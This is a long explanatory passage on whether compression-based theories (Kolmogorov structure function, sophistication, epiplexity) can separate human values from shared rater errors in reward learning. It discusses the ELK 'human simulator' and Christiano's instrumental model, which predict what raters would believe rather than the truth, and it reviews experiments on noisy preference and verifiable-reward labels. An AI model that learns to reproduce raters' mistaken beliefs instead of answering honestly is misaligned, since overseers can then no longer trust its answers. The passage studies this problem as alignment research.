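In a separate discussion, Christiano puts illustrative numbers on this. He calls the model that answers honestly the intended model, and the one that predicts people's answers the instrumental model. Both contain the same description of the world, which might take a trillion bits. The intended model also needs rules for translating that description into natural language, which take perhaps 10,000 bits. The instrumental model only needs to specify where in the description people give their answers, which might take 1,000 bits, so it would be 9,000 bits shorter.

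If people answer 1% of the questions wrongly and the instrumental model predicts every wrong answer, it saves a further 0.081 bits per question. Even if the intended model were 9,000 bits shorter, the instrumental model would have the shorter total code after about 111,000 questions.

### Can the translation pay for itself?

Christiano suggests a way to remove the instrumental model's advantage. A description of the world that includes people must already contain much about how they use language. The learner could therefore specify both ways of answering first and then fill in the details about people, with the condition that both ways give the same answers on a set of reliable examples. Very few possible descriptions of people meet this condition, so the learner needs fewer bits to specify one. With his numbers, the two ways of answering take 11,000 bits, the condition saves about 10,000,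 and the total is again only 1,000 bits more than the description of the world.

This produces a tie, which Christiano would break with better labels. A slower and more careful process, perhaps with help from AI systems, would correct some of the answers that people get wrong. A model that predicts ordinary answers would fail on those examples. A model that predicts the careful process would fit them, but Christiano hopes that it would be more complex than the honest model, most of whose complexity no longer counts against it. He calls the assumptions behind this somewhat heroic.

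*Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a follow-up written after work with Christiano, examines how the saving could fail. It says an honest model could very plausibly reuse the knowledge of language in its description of people, even without any special procedure. But an accurate description of people includes their biases, so the simplest way to reuse it would be to copy everything, mistakes included. The supposedly honest model would then behave just like one that predicts human answers.

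The post also describes an attack on a modified proposal that requires agreement only on questions the modelled person should be able to understand. A description of a person who understands nothing meets this requirement trivially. The description then no longer has to include natural language, so the bits that were supposed to offset those used by the translation never appear. The author considers this basically fatal to the approach.

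Compression can also lead to the human simulator. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reviews 197 proposals for solving the problem. Some would compress the predictor's information to the minimum needed to answer a large set of questions, in the hope that this would leave only honest answers. The Center replies that the shortest encoding might start from what a person would believe and discard every fact that has no meaning for that person. Such an encoding would copy the human simulator's errors. The Center isn't sure that any practical program could compute it, and expects the best compressor to translate directly in some places and imitate people in others.

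This case is very close to the division algorithmic statistics makes. An encoding can keep all the structure in people's answers and still lose the information that would show where the answers are wrong.

### One model, many programs

In a 2025 forum exchange, one participant recommended Kolmogorov's structure function for the related task of identifying the same object, such as a diamond, in two different models of the world. Another objected that the structure function compares programs by the sets they generate and "doesn't say anything about the internal structure of the programs". The objects we care about are part of that internal structure.

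The critic's example is a long video of dogs. One good model of the video might be a simulation of atoms, in which a dog is a stable cloud of atoms. The structure function can show that this model is short and fits the video well, but it doesn't help us find the clouds. Comparing videos doesn't help either.

The objection applies directly to raters. All five explanations in the table above generate the same set of label strings, so in the theory they are one model, with the same $K(S)$, $\log|S|$ and randomness deficiency. The structure function therefore cannot separate them, however much data there is.

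The critic would restrict the models to programs whose parts resemble simple patterns in the data. For example, a program that describes dog-shaped patches in a video would then lead to one that describes the physical objects that cause them. The critic had not found a way to state this precisely, and it is unclear what the equivalent restriction for values would be.

Armstrong and Mindermann also discuss looking inside the program. In their example, Alice plays poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob's confident play suggests that his might be stronger. She calls, which fits two explanations. She may want to win money and believe from the probabilities that her hand is better, or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to charm him, and believe from his behaviour that he will. If we could read her decision procedure, we could check whether it estimates her chances from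 the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether it calls when those chances are high or when they are low.

But we would have to know that a variable labelled as Alice's chance of winning really represents that. A human brain has no labels, so we would have to work out what each part represents. Developers can inspect a reward model's program, but it is a program for predicting raters. It could represent values and biases separately, or combine them in a way that no rater does.

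The brain may not be divided into a planner and a reward function. The critic of Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture expects the simplest account of human behaviour to have many components, none clearly one or the other. People would then have to debate which components an AI system should respect and which it should improve on.

### Adding assumptions about values

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational, so they must share some assumptions beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they concern which values are likely and what counts as reasonable behaviour. No amount of observation can supply them, a limit Armstrong and Mindermann compare with David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is.

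Such an assumption can be short. For example, if the shared error is a liking for length, "Raters don't value length for its own sake" would rule out the second row of the table. In the forum discussion, Armstrong estimated that two bits are enough to exclude the three degenerate pairs. But other pairs nearly as bad would remain, and he thinks that anyone who kept excluding them would end up specifying the right answer by hand.

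Suppose the 1,200-bit rule consists of twelve clauses of 100 bits each, and each clause describes either a value or an error. There are $2^{12}$, or 4,096, ways to sort the clauses, so specifying the right way takes 12 bits, only 1% of the rule's length. The labels don't contain those 12 bits, and a million more labels from the same raters wouldn't either. Real rules won't divide neatly into clauses, so developers would also have to find where the values end and the errors begin.

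One way to add assumptions is to model how raters make mistakes. Models of rater accuracy, for instance, include an assumption about how often each rater is right.

### Modelling what raters believe

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes modelling what the evaluator believes. In OpenAI's experiment, people approved of a robot hand because they mistakenly thought it was holding the ball. Their approval shows that they value grasping, so the learner should attribute it to the behaviour they believed they saw.

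In their theory, an evaluator cares about a list of features, such as whether code is valid and whether it has a security flaw. Let $R_i$ be the value the evaluator places on feature $i$, $\lambda_i$ the extent to which an output really has the feature, and $\epsilon_i$ the extent to which the evaluator believes it does. Then

$$\text{true value} = \sum_i \lambda_i R_i, \qquad \text{rating} = \sum_i \epsilon_i R_i$$

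If we know the features, the evaluator's beliefs and the ratings, we can often solve the second equation for the values and substitute them into the first. Lang and Forré prove that this gives the right answer for every output if the beliefs are varied enough, meaning that the real features of any output are a weighted sum of the feature combinations the evaluator believed were present in the rated outputs.

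One of their examples is a security flaw that the evaluator misses. Suppose valid code is worth 3 to the evaluator and a security flaw −5. A valid program with a hidden flaw is then worth −2, but the evaluator rates it 3. A learner that assumes the evaluator saw everything, and knows from other programs that validity is worth 3, will conclude that the flaw does no harm. If the learner knows that the evaluator missed the flaw, it will attribute the rating to validity alone. The rating then gives it no information about the value of flaws, and it could even infer that they are good. If the evaluator notices a flaw in another valid program and rates that program −2, the learner can work out that flaws are worth −5 and correct the rating of the first program.

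If we know what raters believe, we can separate a value from an error, which we could not do with simplicity alone. But the model of the rater's beliefs is itself a large assumption. Lang and Forré point out that we can always fit a trivial model whose only feature is "goodness" and in which the evaluator has some belief about how much of it each output contains. Knowing that model would require already knowing the values we are looking for. They therefore want models with meaningful features, which should be easier to specify than the values themselves.

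Nobody has a full list of the features people care about, so Lang and Forré also study less exact models. A substitute model is good enough if it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true model allows, and if the ratings still determine the values. They suggest building one from the internal features of a large AI model, but they haven't tested this.

The approach also handles false beliefs more easily than other errors. A rater who favours longer answers usually knows which answer is longer, so if length is one of the features, the preference will count as a value in the equations unless developers set the value of length to zero. If length makes an answer seem more accurate than it is, the model of the rater's beliefs has to include that effect. In both cases, someone has to decide beforehand that the preference for length is an error.

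### Do people have only a few values?

Another reply is that human values might be simple enough to identify. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* argues that evolution could shape motivation only through a few channels in the brain, so behaviour depends on a few dimensions of value. The post applies a formula from inverse reinforcement learning for the number of demonstrations a learner needs. With a long planning horizon, the learner needs at least 20 billion demonstrations for 1,000 dimensions and about 200 times fewer for ten.

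A commenter supports this with experiments in which training a language model on one kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, made it behave badly in general. A few directions in the model's internal activity often controlled the change, which suggests that the model represents good and bad compactly.

Another commenter objects that a concept represented in few dimensions may still need a long description. A language model may also represent "elephant" by a single direction, but we couldn't explain elephants to an alien by sending one number. The direction represents "elephant" only because the rest of the model already contains the concept. The first commenter partly agrees but replies that the description can't be enormous, because a model of about 8 gigabytes holds a decent approximation of goodness along with everything else it stores. That only limits the description to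 about 64 billion bits.

The number of dimensions matters less for separating values from errors than either side suggests. It affects how much data a learner needs, but Armstrong and Mindermann's results hold even when the observer knows a person's behaviour completely. Errors can also have few dimensions. A bias towards longer answers, for example, has only one. The post proposes to test its claim by checking whether predictions of people's choices stop improving after about 150 comparisons, as they should if there are around ten dimensions. Such a result would show how many dimensions people's choices have, but some of those dimensions could be biases.

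## Is the division objective, and can it be computed?

The worked examples so far stated how many bits it takes to describe each rule and each error. We could never be sure of such figures for real labels, and the line between structure and noise also depends on which models and programming language we allow. Reward models raise a further question because they learn with limited computing power, while the theory sets no limit.

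### Approaching the structure function from above

The structure function falls to zero at about $K(x)$ bits, where the model can be $x$ alone. A program that computed the function would therefore give us $K(x)$ to within a constant, and no program can do that. Suppose a 2,000-bit program could. With a few more lines, it could go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity is clearly above a million bits. The extended program would be little more than 2,000 bits long, but it would print a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print, which is a contradiction.

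Proofs have the same limit. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. For any formal system there is a number $L$ such that no proof in the system shows that a particular string has a complexity above $L$, although nearly all long strings do. The paper puts $L$ at a few thousand bits or less in typical cases. Since a string can't contain much more structure than its complexity, nobody could prove that a particular set of labels contains, say, 100,000 bits of structure.

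*An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence* (2022) notes that an algorithm can still approximate the structure function from above, producing better upper bounds until it reaches the true values. But we can't tell when it has reached them, because a shorter program may still be running. Adriaans and Vitányi (2009), in *Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code*, add that each improvement may take arbitrarily long and that the model's fit can get worse even as the total code gets shorter. For example, a new model might drop 100 bits of irrelevant information but miss a regularity worth 60 bits. The total code becomes 40 bits shorter, while the randomness deficiency rises by 60 bits. The model is guaranteed to have nearly the best fit only at the optimum.

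### Strings with no simple model

Even if we knew the whole structure function, it might show no useful division. The string in the earlier example, half random and half zeros, has 2,000 bits and a complexity of about 1,000. Vereshchagin and Shen describe "antistochastic" strings, which can have the same length and complexity but the opposite curve. With a 500-bit model, the half-random string needs 500 more bits, while the antistochastic string needs 1,500, as if the model had copied its first 500 bits. No model does better than such copying until it is allowed about 1,000 bits. The model can then be the string alone, so all the information in the string counts as structure.

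We can show by counting that such strings exist, if we ignore terms of order $\log n$. For each complexity limit below 1,000 bits, we list the sets that would bring the curve too low. Together these sets contain fewer than $2^{2000}$ strings, so at least one string of 2,000 bits belongs to none of them. We take the first such string. A program can find it from the number of programs of up to 1,000 bits that eventually stop, and stating that number takes about 1,000 bits. We can produce the other curves mentioned earlier by changing the sizes of the listed sets.

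Antistochastic strings are extreme cases of the non-stochastic strings mentioned earlier, which have no model that is both simple and well-fitting. Vitányi proves that similar objects with no residual randomness exist when the models are functions.

Rater data are very unlikely to be non-stochastic. Vereshchagin and Shen show that a randomised algorithm has a probability of at most about $2^{-\alpha}$ of producing a string with no well-fitting model of up to $\alpha$ bits. The exact bound includes a factor that depends on the algorithm and the length of the string. Leonid Levin's explanation is that a non-stochastic string contains a lot of information about which programs eventually stop, and a random process has a probability of at most $2^{-d}$ of producing $d$ bits of information about any fixed string. If a randomised program of moderate length could simulate the raters, their labels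 would almost certainly have a reasonably simple model. Vereshchagin and Shen consider it a philosophical question whether non-stochastic strings occur in the real world.

### Optimal models that describe nothing recognisable

A model can also be optimal without containing any information about the data that we would recognise. Vereshchagin and Shen show this with what they call standard descriptions.

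To construct a standard description, we choose a limit of $m$ bits and run all programs up to that length in parallel. Whenever a program stops and outputs a new string, we add the string to a list. Suppose the finished list has 13 strings. Since $13 = 8 + 4 + 1$, we cut it into a block of eight, a block of four and a single string. The tenth string is in the block of four, so that block is its standard description. A realistic list would have roughly $2^m$ strings, but the procedure is the same. The strings in a block are together only because their programs stopped at around the same point in the search, so they need not resemble one another.

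Yet for every model of $x$, there is a standard description that is no more complex and gives a two-part code that is no longer, to within terms of order $\log n$. Vereshchagin and Shen also prove that all standard descriptions of complexity $i$ contain essentially the same information, namely how many strings have a complexity of at most $i$. If we knew that number, we could run the search until it had found that many strings, and we would know the list was complete. The number therefore contains information about halting computations and nothing specific to $x$.

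Vereshchagin and Shen use an old sound recording to show that the minimal sufficient statistic may not give the division we hope for. We would like the statistic to contain the original music and the general character of the noise, and the second part of the code to contain the exact position of each scratch. But two different recordings can have standard descriptions with the same information. If the structure function falls steeply just before it reaches the sufficiency line, choosing another model doesn't help, because every model at that point has the same information as the standard description.

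The same could happen with raters. If two groups with opposite values label the same comparisons, both sets of labels could have optimal models that contain the same information, and that information would not be about either group.

### Strong models as a repair

The proposed repair requires that a short program can find the model from the data, and that this program halts on every input. For example, suppose the model is the set of all strings with the same first half as the data. A short program can find this set by copying the first half, and it produces a set for any string. For a standard description, the obvious program finds the block by running the search until $x$ appears, so it runs forever if given a string that never appears.

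A model is strong if a short program that stops on every input produces it from $x$. This is nearly the same as requiring the model to be one of the non-overlapping sets into which a simple rule divides all strings. The set of strings with the same first half as $x$ meets this condition, because we can group all strings by their first halves.

The repair works in some cases. Alexey Milovanov, whose results the survey includes, proved that some strings have a good strong model but no strong standard description of similar complexity and size. By another theorem, if a strong model is also a minimal sufficient statistic, a short program that always stops can compute it from any other sufficient model. Such a model therefore seems to be what remains after removing all the noise.

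But some strings have good models, none of which is strong. Vereshchagin and Shen call these strings strange. For example, one strange string of 3,000 bits has a complexity of 2,000 bits and a 1,000-bit model that leaves 1,000 bits of noise. Even if we count programs of up to 1,000 bits as short, every strong model of this string needs about 1,000 bits more in either the model or the noise. Strange strings are rare overall, but some sets consist almost entirely of them, so a random draw from such a set would probably be strange. The survey also leaves open whether two strong models of the same string, each as simple as a strong model can be, must contain the same information in this stricter sense.

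Strong models don't remove the errors that raters share. In the running example of 10,000 comparisons, the 1,200-bit rule reproduces every label, so the corresponding set contains only the actual label string. A trivial program can turn any string into a set containing only that string, so this model is strong even though it includes the shared error.

### Two problems for sophistication

Bloem, de Rooij and Adriaans (2015) doubt that sophistication, the amount of structure in a string, is a meaningful number, whether or not it separates values from errors. In *Two Problems for Sophistication*, they consider many published definitions unsound and suggest that no objective measure may be possible. In a talk on the same work, *The problem of Sophistication*, they describe how such definitions can underfit by counting too little as structure, or overfit by counting too much.

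Underfitting comes from using the universal computer as the model, which the theory prevents by allowing only models that always stop. Bloem and colleagues point out that a universal computer with a time limit gets around this rule. They set the limit with the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that the limit doesn't affect any program with a remotely practical running time. The resulting model always stops, has a fixed size and compresses almost any ordinary string as well as possible. In some programming languages, this model always determines the sophistication, so only information that would take an absurdly long time to unpack counts as structure.

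Like the universal program discussed earlier, this model would turn the 1,200-bit rule in the running example into noise.

The model that overfits is the set $\{x\}$, which we normally reject in favour of a simpler sufficient model. Bloem and colleagues show that in some languages every other model takes enough extra bits to fall outside the tolerance, so only $\{x\}$ remains and everything in $x$ counts as structure. The string that ends in 1,000 zeros would have 1,000 bits of structure in such a language, and almost none in an ordinary one.

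A less extreme example shows why a constant can matter so much. Suppose a string's two-part code is 30 bits longer than its shortest description when we use a 50-bit model, and exactly as long as the shortest description when we use an 800-bit model. The string then has 800 bits of structure if we tolerate an excess of 20 bits, but only 50 if we tolerate 40. Changing the programming language could have the same effect.

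Some of the apparent arbitrariness hardly matters. As *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (2020) points out, we could measure a model by the size of the set or by its randomness deficiency instead of its two-part code, but the theorem described earlier links these measures.

The overfitting problem also seems limited in practice. It depends on languages designed to cause it, and a few dozen bits rarely change the result for a strong pattern in a large dataset. The 200-bit error in the running example saves 4,690 bits, so we would learn it in any ordinary language. But the division is arbitrary for a habit that takes 60 bits to describe and saves 65.

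Underfitting is harder to dismiss because the universal program is short in ordinary languages too. We can exclude that program by requiring a model to predict each label from its own comparison alone, as we did earlier, but Kolmogorov's definition doesn't specify which models to allow. Bloem and colleagues therefore seem right that no single number measures the structure in a string regardless of such decisions. They argue that the search for one is a lost cause, though they describe their arguments as informal and say they would be happy to be proved wrong. Once we fix the class of models and a reasonable language, the division is much less arbitrary.

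### Structure for a learner with limited computation

Finzi and colleagues take a different approach and make the division depend on the learner. They consider only programs that run within a time limit $T$. If the data are a random variable $X$, the best program is

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_T} \big\{\, |P| + \mathbb{E}[-\log P(X)] \,\big\}$$

Here $\mathcal{P}_T$ is the set of probability models that run within the limit, $|P|$ is the length of a program in bits, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over possible datasets. If two programs tie, the shorter one wins. The two parts of this minimum have separate names:

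$$S_T(X) = |P^*|, \qquad H_T(X) = \mathbb{E}[-\log P^*(X)]$$

$S_T$ is the **epiplexity**, the structural information that a learner with this much computation can extract. $H_T$ is the **time-bounded entropy**, the part that remains unpredictable to the learner. The formula is ordinary two-part MDL with a time limit. Unlike Kolmogorov's definition, it averages over a random process, so it does not apply to one fixed dataset. A conditional version lets every program read the inputs without counting them toward the description length. For preference data, the inputs would be the comparisons.

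A pseudorandom generator shows what the time limit changes. It is a short program that turns a short random seed into a much longer string, which no fast algorithm can distinguish from a truly random one. Cryptographers believe that such generators exist but have not proved it. If the seed has 256 bits and the output has 10,000, the output's Kolmogorov complexity is at most a little more than 256 bits, because the seed and the generator are enough to reproduce it. But Finzi and colleagues prove that for learners limited to polynomial time, the output has almost 10,000 bits of entropy and almost no epiplexity.

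This is closer to what we mean by a random slip. Researchers who simulate careless raters normally use a pseudorandom generator to choose which labels to flip. With unlimited computation, we could find the seed and predict every slip. A real reward model can't, so the slips are noise to it.

The theory guarantees only a little structure. Finzi and colleagues prove that if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, then some data of length $n$ bits have an epiplexity that grows at least as fast as $\log n$. For 10,000 bits, $\log n$ is only about 13. The evidence for larger amounts of structure comes from experiments.

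### Estimating the description length of a neural network

To estimate epiplexity, we need the length of the shortest program for a trained network. The size of the stored weights is a poor estimate of that length. The 72-billion-parameter reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* would take more than a trillion bits at 16 bits per weight, while 10,000 labels take at most 10,000 bits without any model. Finzi and colleagues therefore encode the training process that produces the weights.

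Their simpler method is prequential coding. In the earlier example of Alice and Bob, suppose that both start with the same untrained network. Alice encodes each label with the current network, and then both train on that label before she sends the next. At the end, Bob has all the labels and the trained network. To estimate the network's share of the message, we subtract the bits that the labels would take with the final network:

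$$|P| \approx \sum_{i} \big[ -\log P_i(z_i) + \log P_{\text{final}}(z_i) \big]$$

Here $z_i$ is the $i$-th item of data and $P_i$ is the network just before it trains on that item. The sum is the area between the loss curve and a horizontal line at the final loss. Here is an invented loss curve for a reward model that passes once through 10,000 labels and ends with a loss of 0.47 bits:

| Labels | Average loss in bits | Excess over the final loss | Bits of structure |
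|---|---|---|---|
| First 2,000 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 660 |
| Next 3,000 | 0.55 | 0.08 | 240 |
| Last 5,000 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 100 |

The estimate is 1,000 bits of structure and 4,700 bits of noise. If the loss never falls, or drops to its final level almost at once, the estimate of structure is small.

Finzi and colleagues give two reasons why this method isn't rigorous. It subtracts one upper bound from another, and the difference need not be a bound on anything. The identity that justifies the subtraction also fails when programs have a time limit.

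The example raises another difficulty, which is our own inference. The structure and the noise add up to 5,700 bits, exactly the length of Alice's message. A short program that trains a network while it predicts the labels would therefore tie with the trained network. The tie-breaking rule selects the short program, and nearly all of the 1,000 bits become noise. Here too, we can avoid the problem by requiring the model to predict each label separately. Finzi and colleagues avoid it in practice because they measure trained networks.

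Their more rigorous method, requential coding, trains a student network on data generated by a teacher. The teacher is usually a series of copies of a network, saved as it trains on the real data. Alice and Bob both have the student, and Alice can send Bob a sample from the teacher in roughly as many bits as the KL divergence between teacher and student. Suppose the teacher gives the left output a 90% chance of being preferred and the student gives it 80%. An ordinary code based on the student would take 0.52 bits on average to send the teacher's label, but the divergence is only 0.05 bits. The message contains what the student still has to learn and leaves out most of the randomness in the label.

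Requential coding gives an explicit program with a known running time, but it is typically two to ten times slower than prequential coding, whose estimate is usually several times larger. The two estimates correlate well across the datasets that Finzi and colleagues tested, particularly among similar datasets, but they may not for other data. With either method, Finzi and colleagues try different network sizes and amounts of training data within a computing budget and keep the combination with the shortest total code.

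### What the experiments found

In one group of experiments, Finzi and colleagues trained language models on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are either 0 or 1. A fixed rule determines each cell's next state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. The models had to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Rule 15 produces a regular pattern, which the models learned quickly, so the data contained little structure or noise. With rule 30, the loss never improved, so the data was all noise to them. With rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly, indicating considerable structure. The programs for the three rules are almost the same length, so Kolmogorov complexity would hardly distinguish them.

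In another experiment, the models had to predict the result of four steps of rule 30 on 32 cells, with some of the starting cells hidden. The loss eventually fell to the number of hidden bits, the best possible result. The computation needed to reach it grew exponentially with that number, and the measured structure grew too. The program that generated the data only applied the rule and hid some cells. The models also had to infer which hidden values were consistent with their input, so they learned more than that program contained.

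The order of the data can also matter. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games, with either the moves or the final position given first. Inferring the moves from the position is much harder than working out the position from the moves. Putting the position first produced a higher loss and more structure, except at small computing budgets, where the difference disappeared. After further training, the position-first models did about as well as the moves-first models on chess puzzles and were clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

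Structure was a tiny share of the information in all the natural data they measured. With a budget of $6 \times 10^{18}$ arithmetic operations and networks of up to 160 million parameters, web text had the most structure, followed by chess games and then small images. More than 99% of the information in the images was noise, such as exact pixel values. Language also ranked first and images last in their estimates for a trillion tokens and $10^{25}$ operations, which they derived from published scaling laws.

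For data that follow such laws, they derive a formula for the structure when computation is no longer the limit:

$$S_\infty = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\, D_0^{\beta}\, \mathcal{D}^{1-\beta}$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the size of the dataset, and $\beta$ and $D_0$ describe how the loss falls with more training data. If $\beta$ is 0.3, ten times as much data contains about five times as much structure.

Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures how much a model learns, not whether what it learns is useful for a particular task. For data from raters, we can add that it also doesn't measure whether what the model learns is right.

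### When noise becomes structure

For most data, Finzi and colleagues expect structure to grow and noise to shrink as learners get more computation. If this holds for preference data, an error that is noise to a weak reward model can become structure to a stronger one. This is an inference from their results, which include no experiment with rater errors.

Suppose people rate answers to their own questions and favour the answer that agrees with their political views, even when it is less accurate. They never state these views, but a careful reader could infer them from hints in a long conversation. A small reward model might learn to prefer accurate answers but be unable to infer the views, so the wrong labels would look random to it. A larger model could infer the views and predict the errors. The raters resemble the cellular automaton with hidden cells because they know their own views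 when they choose an answer, while the reward model has to infer them.

In the running example, 10% of the labels are wrong. If a weaker model can't use the 200-bit rule for the errors within its time limit, it divides the labels into 1,000 bits of structure and 4,690 bits of noise. A stronger model that can use the rule gets 1,200 bits of structure and no noise from the same labels, and it has the lower loss. So a reward model that seems free of a shared error may just be too weak to learn it, and the error may appear when developers train a larger model on the same data.

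More computation can also help with the intended rule. A weak model may be unable to check a proof or notice a subtle security flaw, and would then treat correct labels as noise. We can't tell from the experiments whether a stronger model would gain more in accuracy or in skill at predicting raters' mistakes.

More computation can reduce the measured structure. When Finzi and colleagues trained models on rule 54 with limited computation, the models seemed to learn a growing collection of shortcuts about how patterns move and collide. Above a certain budget, a model that calculated the intermediate steps did better. It appeared to have learned the simple underlying rule, and the measured structure dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues consider such cases uncommon in natural data.

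A reward model could conceivably go through a similar change. A weak model might learn separate rules for length, confidence and flattery, while a stronger one might replace them with a single procedure that predicts what a hurried reader would believe. That procedure would resemble the human simulator described earlier. The description of the errors would become shorter, but the reward model would predict them better.

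### What a structure curve for a reward model would require

In principle, developers could estimate a structure function for a real reward model. They would first have to decide what information every program receives as input. If they start from a pretrained language model, it makes sense to include that model and the comparisons in the input, so that a program's length reflects only what the reward model learns from raters. A bias that the language model already contains would then take very few bits to use.

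They would next set a computing budget and train many reward models, varying the size of the network, the number of labels and the length of training. They would estimate each model's description length and measure its log loss on new labels. The lowest loss at each description length would give an upper estimate of the curve for that budget. Repeating this with larger budgets would show how the boundary between structure and noise moves.

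Requential coding suits this task in one way, because the divergence between two predictions about a single comparison is easy to calculate. But each message between Alice and Bob has an overhead of at least four bits. Sending 10,000 labels separately would add at least 40,000 bits, far more than the labels contain. Sending them in batches of 500 labels, with about 50 bits of new information per batch, would add roughly 190 bits in total. That is acceptable for a 1,000-bit rule but too much for finding a single 60-bit habit.

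The main experiments of Finzi and colleagues cover automata, chess, text, images and video. None uses human preference labels, so they don't provide such a curve, and it isn't clear whether anyone else has published one. To find out where particular errors enter the curve, developers would also need comparisons with labels they already know are wrong. They could flip some labels according to a known rule and record the description length at which the reward model starts to predict the flips.

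## What do neural reward models learn from faulty labels?

According to the earlier calculations, a learner that minimises total code length will ignore random slips once it has enough data, but will learn any shared error that has a short description. Neural reward models minimise only the log loss, with no explicit penalty for model length, so we need experiments to find out whether they behave the same way.

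### How many labels are wrong?

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, estimated the share of faulty labels in five public datasets:

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Number of labels | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
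| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

Pan and colleagues used Cleanlab, an open-source tool that compares each label with the prediction of a classifier trained on other labels from the same dataset. Cleanlab flags a label if the classifier confidently predicts a different one. They say only that the flagged samples "potentially contain noisy preferences".

The two highest figures may reflect the format of the data more than careless raters. HH-RLHF's training set has 160,800 comparisons, half the number of labels in the table, so Pan and colleagues probably split each comparison into two answers and labelled one good and the other bad. A classifier that sees only one answer can't compare it with the other. A calculation original to this reference assumes that the quality of each answer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and that raters always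 choose the better of two. The best guess from a single answer is then "good" if its quality is above 0.5 and "bad" otherwise. That guess contradicts 25% of the labels, although no rater has made a mistake.

HelpSteer's raters scored each answer separately, from 0 to 4, which suits such a classifier better. But Pan and colleagues split these scores into two classes at a threshold, so a one-point difference between two reasonable raters can change the label.

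Cleanlab can also miss errors. If the classifier learns the 200-bit shared error from the running example, it will predict all 1,000 wrong labels, and Cleanlab will have no basis for flagging them. It might instead flag correct labels that follow a rare exception, such as the one for people in crisis. The estimates therefore measure how many labels conflict with one classifier's predictions, which can differ greatly from the number that conflict with what raters value.

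### Random labels and reward models

A cleaner test is to add errors on purpose. *Beyond Binary Preferences* does this with HelpSteer2, a later dataset in which raters compare two answers on a seven-level scale from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). The paper replaced a share of the labels with random levels and trained a reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. It then measured how often the reward model scored the better of two answers higher on two standard tests, RewardBench and RM-Bench.

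A random level often agrees with the original choice. If a rater preferred the left answer, three of the seven levels still favour it, three favour the right answer and one is a tie. We calculated the second column of the table ourselves. It gives the share of choices that the random labels reverse.

| Labels replaced | Choices reversed | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.843 | 0.654 |
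| 25% | 11% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 21% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 32% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 43% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

The code-length account roughly predicts this. If the original labels were perfect and contained no ties, a rule that predicts them would save about 4,200 bits in total over the 8,677 training comparisons when 25% of the labels are random, 1,800 bits at 50% and 440 bits at 75%. A rule longer than the bits it saves would not be worth learning, so the reward model should lose the more complicated parts of the intended rule first and keep the simple ones. When all the labels are random, there is nothing to save, and accuracy falls to about chance.

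However, the fit is loose. The language model already contains a lot of information about good answers before it is trained on any labels, so the raters may need to supply only a few bits. Results also vary from run to run. Accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning questions was 0.619 with 50% random labels but 0.724 with 75%, which is hard to explain unless chance plays a large part.

The same study tested "systematic shift noise", which moves labels one level up or down. Even when every label moved, accuracy on RewardBench was 0.846, slightly above the result for clean data. At the other shift rates, accuracy ranged from 0.808 to 0.829. The reward model fitted the shifted training labels less well but predicted clean ones about as well as before, so it had not memorised the shifts.

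This doesn't show that reward models can resist a shared error, because the direction of each shift is random, and a shift of one level can turn a slight preference into a tie but can never reverse it. To test a shared error, researchers would have to shift labels in a direction that depends on the answers, for example always towards the longer one.

### Wrong answers in reinforcement learning

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) reached a much less reassuring conclusion about a different kind of training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program compares a language model's answer to a question with a stored answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Earlier work had reported that a model trained entirely on incorrect stored answers came within 5% of one trained on correct answers. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of those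 supposedly incorrect answers and found that eight were right. Some questions had several valid answers, and in other cases the program had failed to recognise the same answer in another format.

Zhu and Kang removed 16.4% of the data, which left 12,769 mathematics problems with wrong answers, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. The model's accuracy was 8.5% to 10% lower than after training on clean data, and no better than when they rewarded it only for putting its answer in the right format. Training on random answers was worse still, leaving accuracy 6.7% to 27.8% lower than before training. They also tested several algorithms designed for noisy data. When half of the answers were wrong, the best of these algorithms did about as well as the standard method did on the same data, and more than 3% worse than the standard method did on clean data.

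Zhu and Kang's results differ from those of the reward-model experiment partly because the percentages mean different things. Replacing every label in HelpSteer2 reverses only 43% of the choices, whereas every stored answer in Zhu and Kang's main experiment is wrong. The results are closer at lower rates, with accuracy falling by only 1.5% when 10% of the stored answers were wrong.

The errors also reach the language model in different ways. A reward model learns one scoring rule from thousands of comparisons, so random errors in some of them can cancel out before the language model is trained on the scores. Verifiable rewards have no such step, so if the stored answer to a question is wrong, every correct attempt at that question gets no reward.

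Qwen2.5-Math-7B itself had produced the wrong answers in the main experiment, so they were not random either and had a short description relative to that model. Training could reward the model for repeating its own mistakes, which Zhu and Kang call a confirmation bias loop.

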